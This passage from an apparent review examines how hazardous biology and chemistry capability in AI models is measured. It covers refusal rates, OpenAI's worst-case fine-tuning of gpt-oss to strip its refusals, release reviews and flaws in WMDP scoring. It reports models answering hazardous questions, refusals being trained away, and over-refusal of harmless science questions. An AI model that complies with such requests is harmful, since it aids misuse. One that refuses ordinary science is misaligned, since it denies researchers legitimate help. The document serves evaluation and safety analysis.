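| GPT-5.4 | General | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 53.7% | 54.7% | 2.63 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | General | 64.9% | 16.8% | 2.38 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Science | 68.0% | 10.8% | 2.47 | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.65 | 1.48 | 0.78 |
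| o3 | General | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.23 | 2.05 | 0.60 |

The science systems' answers were mostly incomplete. All three systems averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 for executability, where 2 means that a plan is partly formed but blocked by critical gaps, and 3 means that it is mostly complete. Their net-new risk averaged below 2, the rating for material that is easy to find online. A few answers may have been much worse than these averages, but the systems did not regularly supply workable plans that a person could not have found elsewhere.

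Nor did specialization make the answers clearly more usable. Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest that domain expertise without safety training may increase risk by making harmful answers more detailed. But the three science systems averaged 2.32 for executability and 1.83 for net-new risk, compared with 2.22 and 1.77 for the 19 general models that the team tested as ordinary chat systems. S1-VL-32B and Qwen3.5-35B, which are similar in size, make the point more directly. The science model's overall score was about half as high again, yet its answers were slightly less executable. It scored worse because it refused less. (Qwen3.5-35B was also the judging model, so it may have treated its own answers differently.)

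InternAgent had the second-highest overall score of the 31 systems, again mainly because it refused so little. Its name suggests that it is an agent, a system that searches and plans over many steps, which may explain its low refusal rate better than its scientific focus does. Agents built on general models often refused less too. OpenAI's o3 declined 82.2 per cent of hazardous questions as a chat model, but its research-agent version declined 45.0 per cent. Not all scientific models were as compliant as InternAgent, and Intern-S1-Pro refused more often than Claude Opus 4.6.

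S1-VL-32B and GPT-5.4 reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered about four in five hazardous questions, but its answers were among the least usable in the study. S1-VL-32B answered little more than half, with more usable content per answer. Li, Xiong and colleagues interpret GPT-5.4's results as a different approach to safety, in which the model replies but leaves out what would make the reply dangerous. Low executability therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 knew less, since it can come from restraint as well as ignorance. Restraint is a less plausible explanation for a specialist model that has had little safety training.

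Answer quality is also hard to compare because each model answered a different set of questions. o3's high executability was measured only on the 18 per cent of questions it did not refuse. Those questions may have been easy to answer completely, or their hazard may have been hard to recognise.

*SciHazard* also does not test the claim about small models, because it included no small model tuned for chemistry or biology. Intern-S1-Pro is not small, as its developers describe it as "trillion scale". The published scores also combine all 12 disciplines, which include law and economics. Nobody has yet applied this kind of scoring to BioMistral, ChemDFM or SciGLM, the specialist models whose willingness to answer caused the most concern.

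### Refusing harmless science

The three science systems refused only 0 to 11 per cent of the harmless questions in *SciHazard*, a benefit to legitimate researchers that violation rates don't measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8 per cent of the harmless questions but only 54.5 per cent of the hazardous ones. *SafeSci* (2026), which tested 24 language models on scientific safety, also reports varying degrees of excessive refusal. It found that further training on a dedicated safety dataset made models significantly safer, which suggests that developers of specialist models could correct weak refusals.

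Unneeded refusals can distort tests of ability as well. In their property-prediction tests, Formont and colleagues measure how closely a model's predictions follow the true values, using a correlation r, and then adjust it for predictions that the model failed or declined to give:

adjusted score = (r + 1) × share of valid predictions − 1.

A model with a correlation of 0.6 that gives a valid prediction for only 80 per cent of the molecules scores 1.6 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.28. The adjustment is reasonable for a chemist who needs an answer every time, but the adjusted score would underestimate what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

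## Developers' worst-case tuning and release reviews

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to train away its refusals and then train it further for a harmful purpose. Research groups built the specialist models compared so far for useful science, so their scores may understate what tuning for harm could achieve. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model, in August 2025. Its staff made the model as capable as they could at tasks relevant to biological weapons and then measured its performance.

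### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say they thought the experiment necessary because earlier reviews of open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, whereas a determined attacker would modify the model first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

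The team made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and another that they also tuned for biology and web search. They compared these with a non-refusing version of o3, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

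OpenAI created or adapted four of the tests. The table combines the team's results with the human scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release.

| Test | Task | Human experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus answer) | 1 point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
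| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median); 54% (higher threshold) | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Behind | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Behind | Significantly ahead of all three |

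The tuned model's one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. In the model card, OpenAI puts o3 first on the same test. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a lead that disappears between near-identical versions is weak evidence of a difference between the models. The small lead over DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA is also weak evidence, because the test has 108 questions and a single run scoring near 40 per cent has a standard error of almost 5 points.

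How the models compare with people depends heavily on the task. Every model beat the 80th-percentile expert on Tacit Knowledge, and the tuned gpt-oss passed the expert baseline for written answers about threats. But no model reached the median expert on ProtocolQA or the 36.4 per cent threshold on TroubleshootingBench, although the team had given gpt-oss extra training in finding errors in procedures. Those two tests are closer to the help a person in a laboratory would need.

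SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In SecureBio's wider evaluation, which included manual probing by experts, the tuned model was below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues concluded from these results that the release would add little risk. The tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but by small margins. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level that gpt-oss reached without web access or extra tuning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also decided that the tuned model had not reached High, and the company released the weights.

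### Where the improvement came from

The training substantially improved many of the biology scores, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and making better use of the web. Neither change adds much biological knowledge to the model itself. On Gryphon Free Response, for example, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, so much of the tuned model's rise past the experts came from answering the questions at all.

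This affects how one should calculate the share of the gap that tuning closes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a released model scores 0 because it refuses, 40 once its refusals are gone, and 42 after biology tuning as well, while a frontier model scores 50. Measured from the released model, the share is

(42 − 0) / (50 − 0) = 0.84.

Measured from the version that no longer refuses, it is

(42 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.20.

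The second figure is the right one for the claim about domain tuning because it excludes what the model knew before tuning. The first includes that knowledge, which makes it look as if domain tuning nearly produced a frontier model.

In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, the original gpt-oss never refused, and web access rarely helped. After the team tuned it on hacking challenges, its score on the hardest set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. So tuning for the domain achieved little where there were no refusals to remove. This comparison is limited evidence, because cybersecurity and biology call for different abilities and the team had only 264 training challenges.

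OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of biology-related text. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini as a result, since o4-mini performed about as well on general tests and had not had its biology text cut in the same way. But once neither model refused requests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology too. The team suggests that an attacker may therefore gain little from further pretraining on biology, at least in the short term.

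That inference is reasonable but uncertain. The two models differ in other ways that could have hidden a loss, and a model trained on less text about a subject may still have seen the few documents that matter most. The team lists further pretraining among the things that might have raised the scores, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, but it did not try this. OpenAI's experiment therefore tested a method similar to those behind ether0 and the Genentech models, which rely on practice at tasks, but not the one behind BioMistral and ChemDFM, which rely on further pretraining.

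### Objections to OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and also judged whether that was safe. It partly addressed this conflict of interest by asking three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent.

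METR (2025) has published an account of its part in the review, which was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to judge the model's overall capabilities or the merits of the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR made one material edit, removing a reference to a confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

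Within those limits, METR considers that OpenAI addressed five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check that the tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but its reviewers could not have examined the undisclosed thresholds.

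The comparison is also open to criticism because OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. Tuning them would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's small advantage, which would strengthen the claim of low marginal risk. The omission, however, weakens any reassurance about the open-weight models that were already available, since somebody could tune those as well.

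o3 was not a demanding standard either. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, which it had released in July 2025, as High in biology, and later models have long since overtaken o3. For the strong form of the claim about domain tuning, this makes OpenAI's result more telling. The tuned gpt-oss trailed o3 on three of four tests, so it would presumably have trailed the real frontier by more. For safety, the comparison with o3 matters only because OpenAI judged o3 to be below High, and newer models do not alter that judgement. But it was OpenAI's judgement, made against criteria that it has not published.

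The strongest objection to applying the gpt-oss-120b experiment to specialist models is that gpt-oss-120b is a different kind of model. It has 117 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as BioMistral, though it uses only about 5 billion per token. It had also been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use before the experiment, so the team expected targeted rather than dramatic improvements. A weaker base model has more room to improve, as the Genentech models showed. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-20b, which is closer in size to most specialist models, but the experiment concentrated on the larger model.

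METR mentions a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This is roughly how specialist models are made. Such a company may have no harmful intent, and it could have more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's scenario. The experiment is good evidence that a moderately funded attacker would not have made gpt-oss much more capable than o3 in biology, but it is weaker evidence about what a well-funded, well-meaning company might release by accident.

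### A larger gain in chemistry

The main opposing evidence is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which reports that tuning open-weight models closed about 40 per cent of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between them and an unrestricted frontier model.

Closing 40 per cent of the gap supports the weak form of the claim and contradicts the strong form. That share is far larger than the 2 per cent that tuning closed for MolInst on laboratory safety, or the 9 per cent of the WMDP chemistry gap expected from the medical models' gains. Developers built those specialists for ordinary scientific uses. The difference is a reason not to treat the modest scores of published specialists as the most that tuning can achieve.

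It contradicts OpenAI's result less directly than it may appear to. OpenAI tuned for biology and started from a model already close to o3, so the gap was smaller. Still, closing two-fifths of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model is a substantial gain, and a release review that never tunes the model would miss it.

### Marginal and absolute thresholds

Whether such a gain should stop a release depends on whether the developer uses a marginal or an absolute threshold. A marginal threshold limits how much a new model may add to what people can already obtain. An absolute threshold caps a released model's capability, regardless of what else is available. OpenAI's High threshold is closer to an absolute one because it depends on what a novice could achieve, not on the strength of rival models.

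Suppose that a hazard test runs from 0 to 100, that real danger begins above 60, and that the best open-weight model scores 40. Developers agree to release a new model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best existing one. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, and after n releases of the largest permitted size the best score is

40 + 3n.

The sixth release scores 58 and the seventh scores 61. Every developer has followed the rule by adding no more than 3 points, but the seventh model is over the danger line. The marginal rule then allows any number of further models that score 61, because none of them adds any points.

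An absolute threshold of 60 would have stopped the seventh model. Used alone, though, it would also have allowed the first developer to go straight from 40 to 59, releasing a model that scored 19 points higher than what people had the day before and leaving little time for anyone to prepare. The two thresholds guard against different failures, so there is a good case for applying both.

Wallace and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could bring the frontier to a dangerous level without any single large step.

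A defender of the marginal approach can reply that withholding the eighth model achieves very little once the seventh is public, and is mostly right about that one decision. But developers usually expect each other to release something soon, and if each uses that expectation to justify its own release, together they raise the baseline they all cite. Two models with the same score may also differ in how easily people can run or retrain them and in how often they invent facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such differences.

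OpenAI changed the baseline for comparison during its review of gpt-oss. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out, and says these models had advanced so far that gpt-oss did not significantly raise the state of the art. Gpt-oss itself had not become safer, but its marginal risk had fallen because other developers had released their models first.

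### How later reviews used the baseline

gpt-oss-120b soon became part of the baseline for others. Meta compared its coding model, CWM, with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, and Reflection compared Beam with 12 open-weight models, again including gpt-oss-120b. Both developers used SecureBio's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, which need more specific know-how than WMDP. On these tests a question may have several correct options, and a model must choose all of them and no others.

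| Test | Human experts | CWM | Best model in Meta's baseline | Beam | Best model in Reflection's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 32.7% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 21–22% | 23.8% | 40.7% | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The best baseline score is 12 to 16 points higher in Reflection's review than in Meta's. Part of the difference may come from changes to the questions, as Reflection used a newer version of the virology test. But as in the numerical example, a higher baseline lets every later release score higher without exceeding it.

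Beam came first on the test about human pathogens, but a lead of 0.3 points on 100 questions is a tie, and a marginal rule counts it as no increase. All 13 models in the comparison beat the human experts on this test by at least 17 points, so an absolute threshold at the experts' level would have excluded them all. That would be a poor threshold, because answering questions is not the same as working with a pathogen, but the example shows that a marginal verdict reveals little about the level the whole group has reached.

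Meta's case for releasing CWM is simpler because CWM was weaker. It scored about as well as human experts on the three tests, roughly 15 to 17 points below gpt-oss-120b. It also came last on most of the other biology tests. On one that involves finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, however, it scored 17.7 per cent, ahead of two of the three comparison models but behind gpt-oss-120b, which scored 25.0 per cent. Meta placed CWM within the "moderate" level of its own risk framework and concluded that the release added no risk beyond that posed by existing models.

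Meta did not try worst-case tuning on CWM. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert at developing language models, and it left such tests for future reviews. The assumption is weak, since one expert can tune a model and share the result with people who have no expertise. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models already circulate.

Even so, the conclusion about CWM probably survives. Someone willing to tune a model for biology would do better to start from gpt-oss-120b. If tuning closed 40 per cent of CWM's gap to that model on the pathogen test, CWM's score would become

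31.2 + 0.40 × (48.1 − 31.2) ≈ 38,

still 10 points below gpt-oss-120b with no tuning. Borrowing a share from chemistry makes this only a rough illustration, but CWM would need to gain far more from tuning than its rivals did before it became the better choice.

### Reflection's trial with novices

Reflection went beyond question sets by testing whether people could use the model's help. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave ten a pre-launch version of Beam and ten Kimi K3, without telling them which they had. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work. An expert then scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

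The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Almost all of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3, whose score of 56 was about 85 per cent of that group's total. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. Reflection does not claim that the difference is statistically significant, and it concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

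The trial is too small to support that. If no one in a group of ten achieves a high score, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as about 26 per cent, because

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Even if about a quarter of novices could write a good plan with Beam, about one in 20 groups of ten novices would include nobody who could. One person's high score with Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with a statement that the model is of no material help. That person may have had unusual ability or luck, but a misuse assessment has to account for exceptional users.

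The trial also had no group that worked without either model, so it can compare Beam with Kimi K3, as a marginal rule requires, but cannot measure how much either one helps in absolute terms. The result is mildly reassuring for Reflection's narrower purpose, since nothing in it suggests that Beam is more useful to a novice than a model that was already free to download.

In the biology tests, Beam also kept its safety training. It declined 64.6 per cent of high-risk biological requests on a separate test, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. These refusals help protect against casual misuse, but they do not show how a retrained version would behave. Refusals lowered Beam's capability scores only slightly. It declined 4.9 per cent of a set of advanced biology questions, and excluding them raised its accuracy from 37.9 to 39.8 per cent.

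Reflection rated Beam's effect on both biological and chemical weapons as "Limited". It defines the term relative to similar open-weight models, so the rating would not change if Beam and those models all became more dangerous at the same pace. OpenAI's review of its own model was more demanding, because it applied an absolute threshold as well as a marginal comparison and tried to find out how dangerous the model could be made.

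All three reviews cover chemistry in much less depth than biology. OpenAI's four main tests are all biological, although its risk category also includes chemical weapons. Meta used WMDP for chemistry, and Reflection relied mainly on WMDP too, along with an outside assessment. Yet tuning reportedly closed 40 per cent of the gap to a frontier model in chemistry, and small specialist models such as ether0 have beaten much larger general models at particular chemistry tasks.

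A review of a specialist chemistry model would need to assess each ability separately. Suppose that the best open general model scores 60 for explanation, 60 for planning and 20 for designing molecules, and that a new specialist scores 10, 10 and 60. The general model averages about 47 and the specialist about 27, so the specialist would easily pass a review that compared only averages. But a person could use the better model for each task and get 60 on all three, a gain of 40 points in designing molecules. A marginal test should therefore measure what the new model adds to the tools people already have, including when they use them together.

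## Errors and limits of multiple-choice hazard scores

Meta and Reflection both relied on WMDP when they reviewed their models for chemical risk, and much of the evidence that specialist models trail frontier models comes from the same test. Unreadable answers explain some of the specialist models' lowest scores, but a score can mislead even when every answer is readable. The model may have trained on the questions, may be able to guess the answer from the options, or may be too strong for the test to distinguish it from other strong models.

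The direction of the error matters most for the strong form of the claim. The specialists score below the generalists on WMDP, so if an error has raised the specialists' scores, the true gap is wider and the strong form is even harder to support. A specialist could be level with the frontier only if an error has raised the generalists' scores or lowered its own.

### Leaked questions

WMDP's questions and answers have been public since March 2024, so developers of later models may have trained on them, either knowingly or by collecting web pages that contain them. When Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss for biology, they deliberately trained it on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, along with GPQA's biology questions and a set of molecular cloning problems. A WMDP score for that model would show little except that it had learned the answers, and the team reported its results on other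 tests.

Leakage could have exaggerated the generalists' lead in the Oak Ridge comparison, because all three are newer than WMDP and may have trained on its questions. Galactica and FORGE are older than WMDP, so neither can have done so.

It is possible to work out how much leakage that would take. Suppose that a model would get a share a of the questions right without any leak, and that it has memorised the answers to a random share L of the test. Then

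score = a + L(1 − a).

If o4-mini really knew no more chemistry than Galactica, a would be 0.449. To reach its actual score of 0.721, it would need

L = (0.721 − 0.449) / (1 − 0.449) ≈ 0.49.

It would have to have memorised about half of the chemistry questions and, by the same calculation, about two-thirds of the biology questions, which seems unlikely. The generalists also beat every specialist on the open-ended chemistry questions that GPT-4o wrote for the Oak Ridge study, and none of the models is likely to have memorised those questions.

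The small general models' lead is less secure. Qwen-2.5-7B could have overtaken Galactica by memorising about 16 per cent of the chemistry questions and 28 per cent of the biology ones. The best check would be to test the models on a private set of similar questions. A model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. Li and colleagues ran this check on Zephyr-7B, but not on Qwen-2.5-7B or any of the models in the Oak Ridge study.

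Leakage could favour a specialist that developers tuned after March 2024. If they trained it on public biology questions, as OpenAI did, the specialist might score very well on WMDP without being more dangerous. Models with web search can also look up answers during a test. In its protocol tests, OpenAI blocked certain sources, including a website that publishes laboratory procedures.

### Questions that give away their answers

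*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, almost twice what random guessing would achieve. The team then gave three general models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 per cent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 per cent. The three models all chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8 per cent. The team removed those questions as guessable and kept the other 868 as a cleaned test.

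Leakage is a poor explanation for these results, because Llama 3.3 did best and its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. Luck is also a poor explanation, because if the three models had succeeded independently at those rates, all three would have been right on about 14 per cent of the questions, less than half the actual figure. They were evidently responding to the same cues. Some of those cues may involve real knowledge, since a model that knows biology may notice that three of the options are false whatever the question was. The guessable questions therefore still test knowledge, though weakly.

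Guessable questions usually make a weak model look closer to a strong one. If guesses succeed at a rate g instead of one time in four, the accuracy of a model that knows a share k of the answers becomes k + (1 − k)g, and the gap between a strong model and a weak one is

gap = (k_strong − k_weak)(1 − g).

The higher g is, the smaller the gap becomes. Take a specialist that knows 30 per cent of the answers and a frontier generalist that knows 80 per cent. On sound four-option questions, where g is 0.25, they score 47.5 and 85 per cent, a gap of 37.5 points. On guessable questions with g at 0.75, they score 82.5 and 95 per cent, a gap of only 12.5 points. If 32 per cent of the test is guessable, the overall gap is

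0.32 × 12.5 + 0.68 × 37.5 = 29.5 points,

which hides about a fifth of the real difference.

O'Brien and colleagues' own results show a smaller effect of this kind. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter general model and stopped once it scored about 50 per cent on WMDP biology, so it can serve as a weak model here. The table compares it with some stronger small models. The last column comes from a version of the test that shows the model only the question, then checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability after adjusting for length. This version has 1,076 questions because it omits those that make no sense without their options.

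| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Cleaned test | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

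Llama 3.1 8B leads the weak model by 15.8 points on the guessable questions and by 21.4 on the cleaned test. After correction for chance, the weak model appears to have 59 per cent of Llama's knowledge when scored on all the questions, but 46 per cent when scored on the cleaned test.

The effect is sometimes reversed. The weak model trailed Gemma-3 4B Instruct and OLMo-2 7B Instruct by slightly more on the guessable questions than on the cleaned ones. Those two models had extra training in following instructions, which may have made them better at using cues. A specialist that is poor at using cues could likewise score worse relative to other models on guessable questions, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test any of the specialists. They also left out WMDP's chemistry questions, which may be more or less guessable than the biology ones.

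Hiding the options also reversed the order of Tulu-3 and Llama. Tulu-3 trailed by 3 points on the cleaned test but led by 3.5 points with the options hidden. The reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rank models of similar ability on one format alone.

### Higher scores without new knowledge

Guessable questions are a more serious problem for the weak form of the claim, because tuning often adds only a few points and guessable questions can account for most of such a gain. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3 4B answered 36 more WMDP biology questions correctly than the base version, and 25 of the 36 were guessable. Guessable questions make up a third of the test and measure biology less well than the rest.

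O'Brien and colleagues also trained their 6.9-billion-parameter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out material that might teach it hazardous biology. Its score on the cleaned test rose by about 2 points. A second model, whose earlier training data they had filtered in the same way, gained almost the same amount. If a chemistry or biology specialist beat its base by 2 points on WMDP, practice with the format could therefore explain the whole gain. Such practice is less likely to explain the average gain of 1.6 points that Jeong and colleagues found in medicine, because they had given both the specialists and the bases practice on each test.

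The same team tried to lower hazard scores by training models on false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers with incorrect technical content, then added the rewritten papers to a late stage of training. In many cases the models' scores went up. The team suspects, but did not establish, that text resembling biology helped the models use the cues in the questions. They deliberately kept basic facts intact in one set of papers, so the models may also have learned some true biology from it. Even so, training on domain text can evidently raise a hazard score without teaching the advanced facts the test is meant to measure.

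### Ceilings

If some questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, even a model that knew everything would score below 100 per cent, and the best models' scores would bunch together below that limit. This may be happening on WMDP biology, where Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini all scored between 85.1 and 87.7 per cent, a range barely larger than sampling error. The same four models' chemistry scores varied more widely, from 69.4 to 79.4 per cent.

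A ceiling lowers the frontier model's score but not the specialist's, so it narrows the gap between them. It also inflates the share of the gap that tuning appears to close, because the calculation divides the specialist's gain by a gap that is too small.

In Meta's results, gpt-oss-120b's lead over CWM grew from 8 points on WMDP biology to 17 on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which gives a rough idea of the size of the compression effect. The two tests cover different knowledge and use different scoring, so not all of the increase comes from compression. But CWM outscored Galactica and SciGLM by at least 15 points on WMDP biology, so either of them is unlikely to do well on the virology test, where CWM scored poorly.

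### Harder tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection used the 107 of the test's 279 questions that do not need images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for selecting exactly the correct ones. Guessing adds far less to scores than it does on WMDP, because n statements allow 2ⁿ − 1 possible selections. A random guess succeeds one time in 15 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

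This scoring rule can also make models look further apart than they are. Suppose that a question has six statements and that a model judges each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. Two models that judge 90 and 80 per cent of statements correctly would score

0.90⁶ ≈ 0.53

0.80⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A difference of 10 points per statement becomes one of 27 points per question, so the experts may have known more than a fifth of the material even though they scored 21.1 per cent. A specialist model that follows instructions badly would lose further points because the test requires an exact set of letters. A gap on this test could therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge, whereas a gap on WMDP usually understates it.

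SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test uses the same format, and the top five models in Reflection's tests scored within 1 point of one another on it. SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 questions about research scenarios. They require written answers, so there are no options to choose from, but a judge has to grade them. Reflection used a jury of three language models, all among the 13 it was testing. The jury followed rubrics written by experts, which limits any favouritism but may not remove it.

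LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of practical biology tasks, includes ProtocolQA, in which a model chooses the explanation for a failed procedure from several options. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a search tool for the life sciences, reports that human experts correctly answered 87.0 per cent of the ProtocolQA questions they attempted, and GPT-5.4 74.3 per cent. When OpenAI removed the options, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54 per cent. The two results come from different experts and use different measures, so the drop is only a loose indication of how much the options help.

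Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote *LABBench2* as a harder successor because models had nearly reached the maximum score, or passed human experts, on parts of the original benchmark. Its 125 protocol questions require written answers and use longer procedures, and some require the model to find the mistake in a full document. On task types that both benchmarks share, models' accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower on *LABBench2*.

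OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge includes questions whose answers might require contacting a paper's authors. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD biologists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that were not online, which protects the test against leakage. But Wallace and colleagues scored models on only 52 of its questions, so a score near the expert threshold has a standard error of almost 7 points.

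On OpenAI's own tests, models in 2025 beat most experts at tacit knowledge but not at finding errors in procedures. The table gives the expert baselines and the best recent results on the other tests. Reflection tested only open-weight models, so closed frontier models may do better on the first three tests.

| Test | Answer format | Expert baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | All correct statements | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
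| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | All correct statements | 31% | Beam, 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology | Written | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| ProtocolQA, original | Multiple choice | 87.0% (precision) | GPT-5.4, 74.3% (precision) |
| ProtocolQA2, from *LABBench2* | Written | – | ProtoPilot, 63.2% |

ProtoPilot comes closest to being a specialist. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that it narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro with tools, which scored 62.0 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, which scored 59.0 per cent. Its lead over Gemini was less than two questions. ProtoPilot is a whole system for planning and running experiments, so its score does not isolate what domain tuning adds to a language model.

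None of these evaluations reports a score for BioMistral, ChemDFM, ChemLLM, SciGLM or Galactica. The specialists' hazardous knowledge has been measured mainly with WMDP, the easiest of these tests. The closest substitute is OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss, a much larger model that was strong before tuning. The harder tests are almost all in biology, so they offer little check on the chemistry specialists.

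Multiple-choice scores do not measure practical help, because a person in a laboratory must also know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, some with access to frontier models chosen for their performance on biology benchmarks and the rest with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. Only about four or five people succeeded in each group, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the models.
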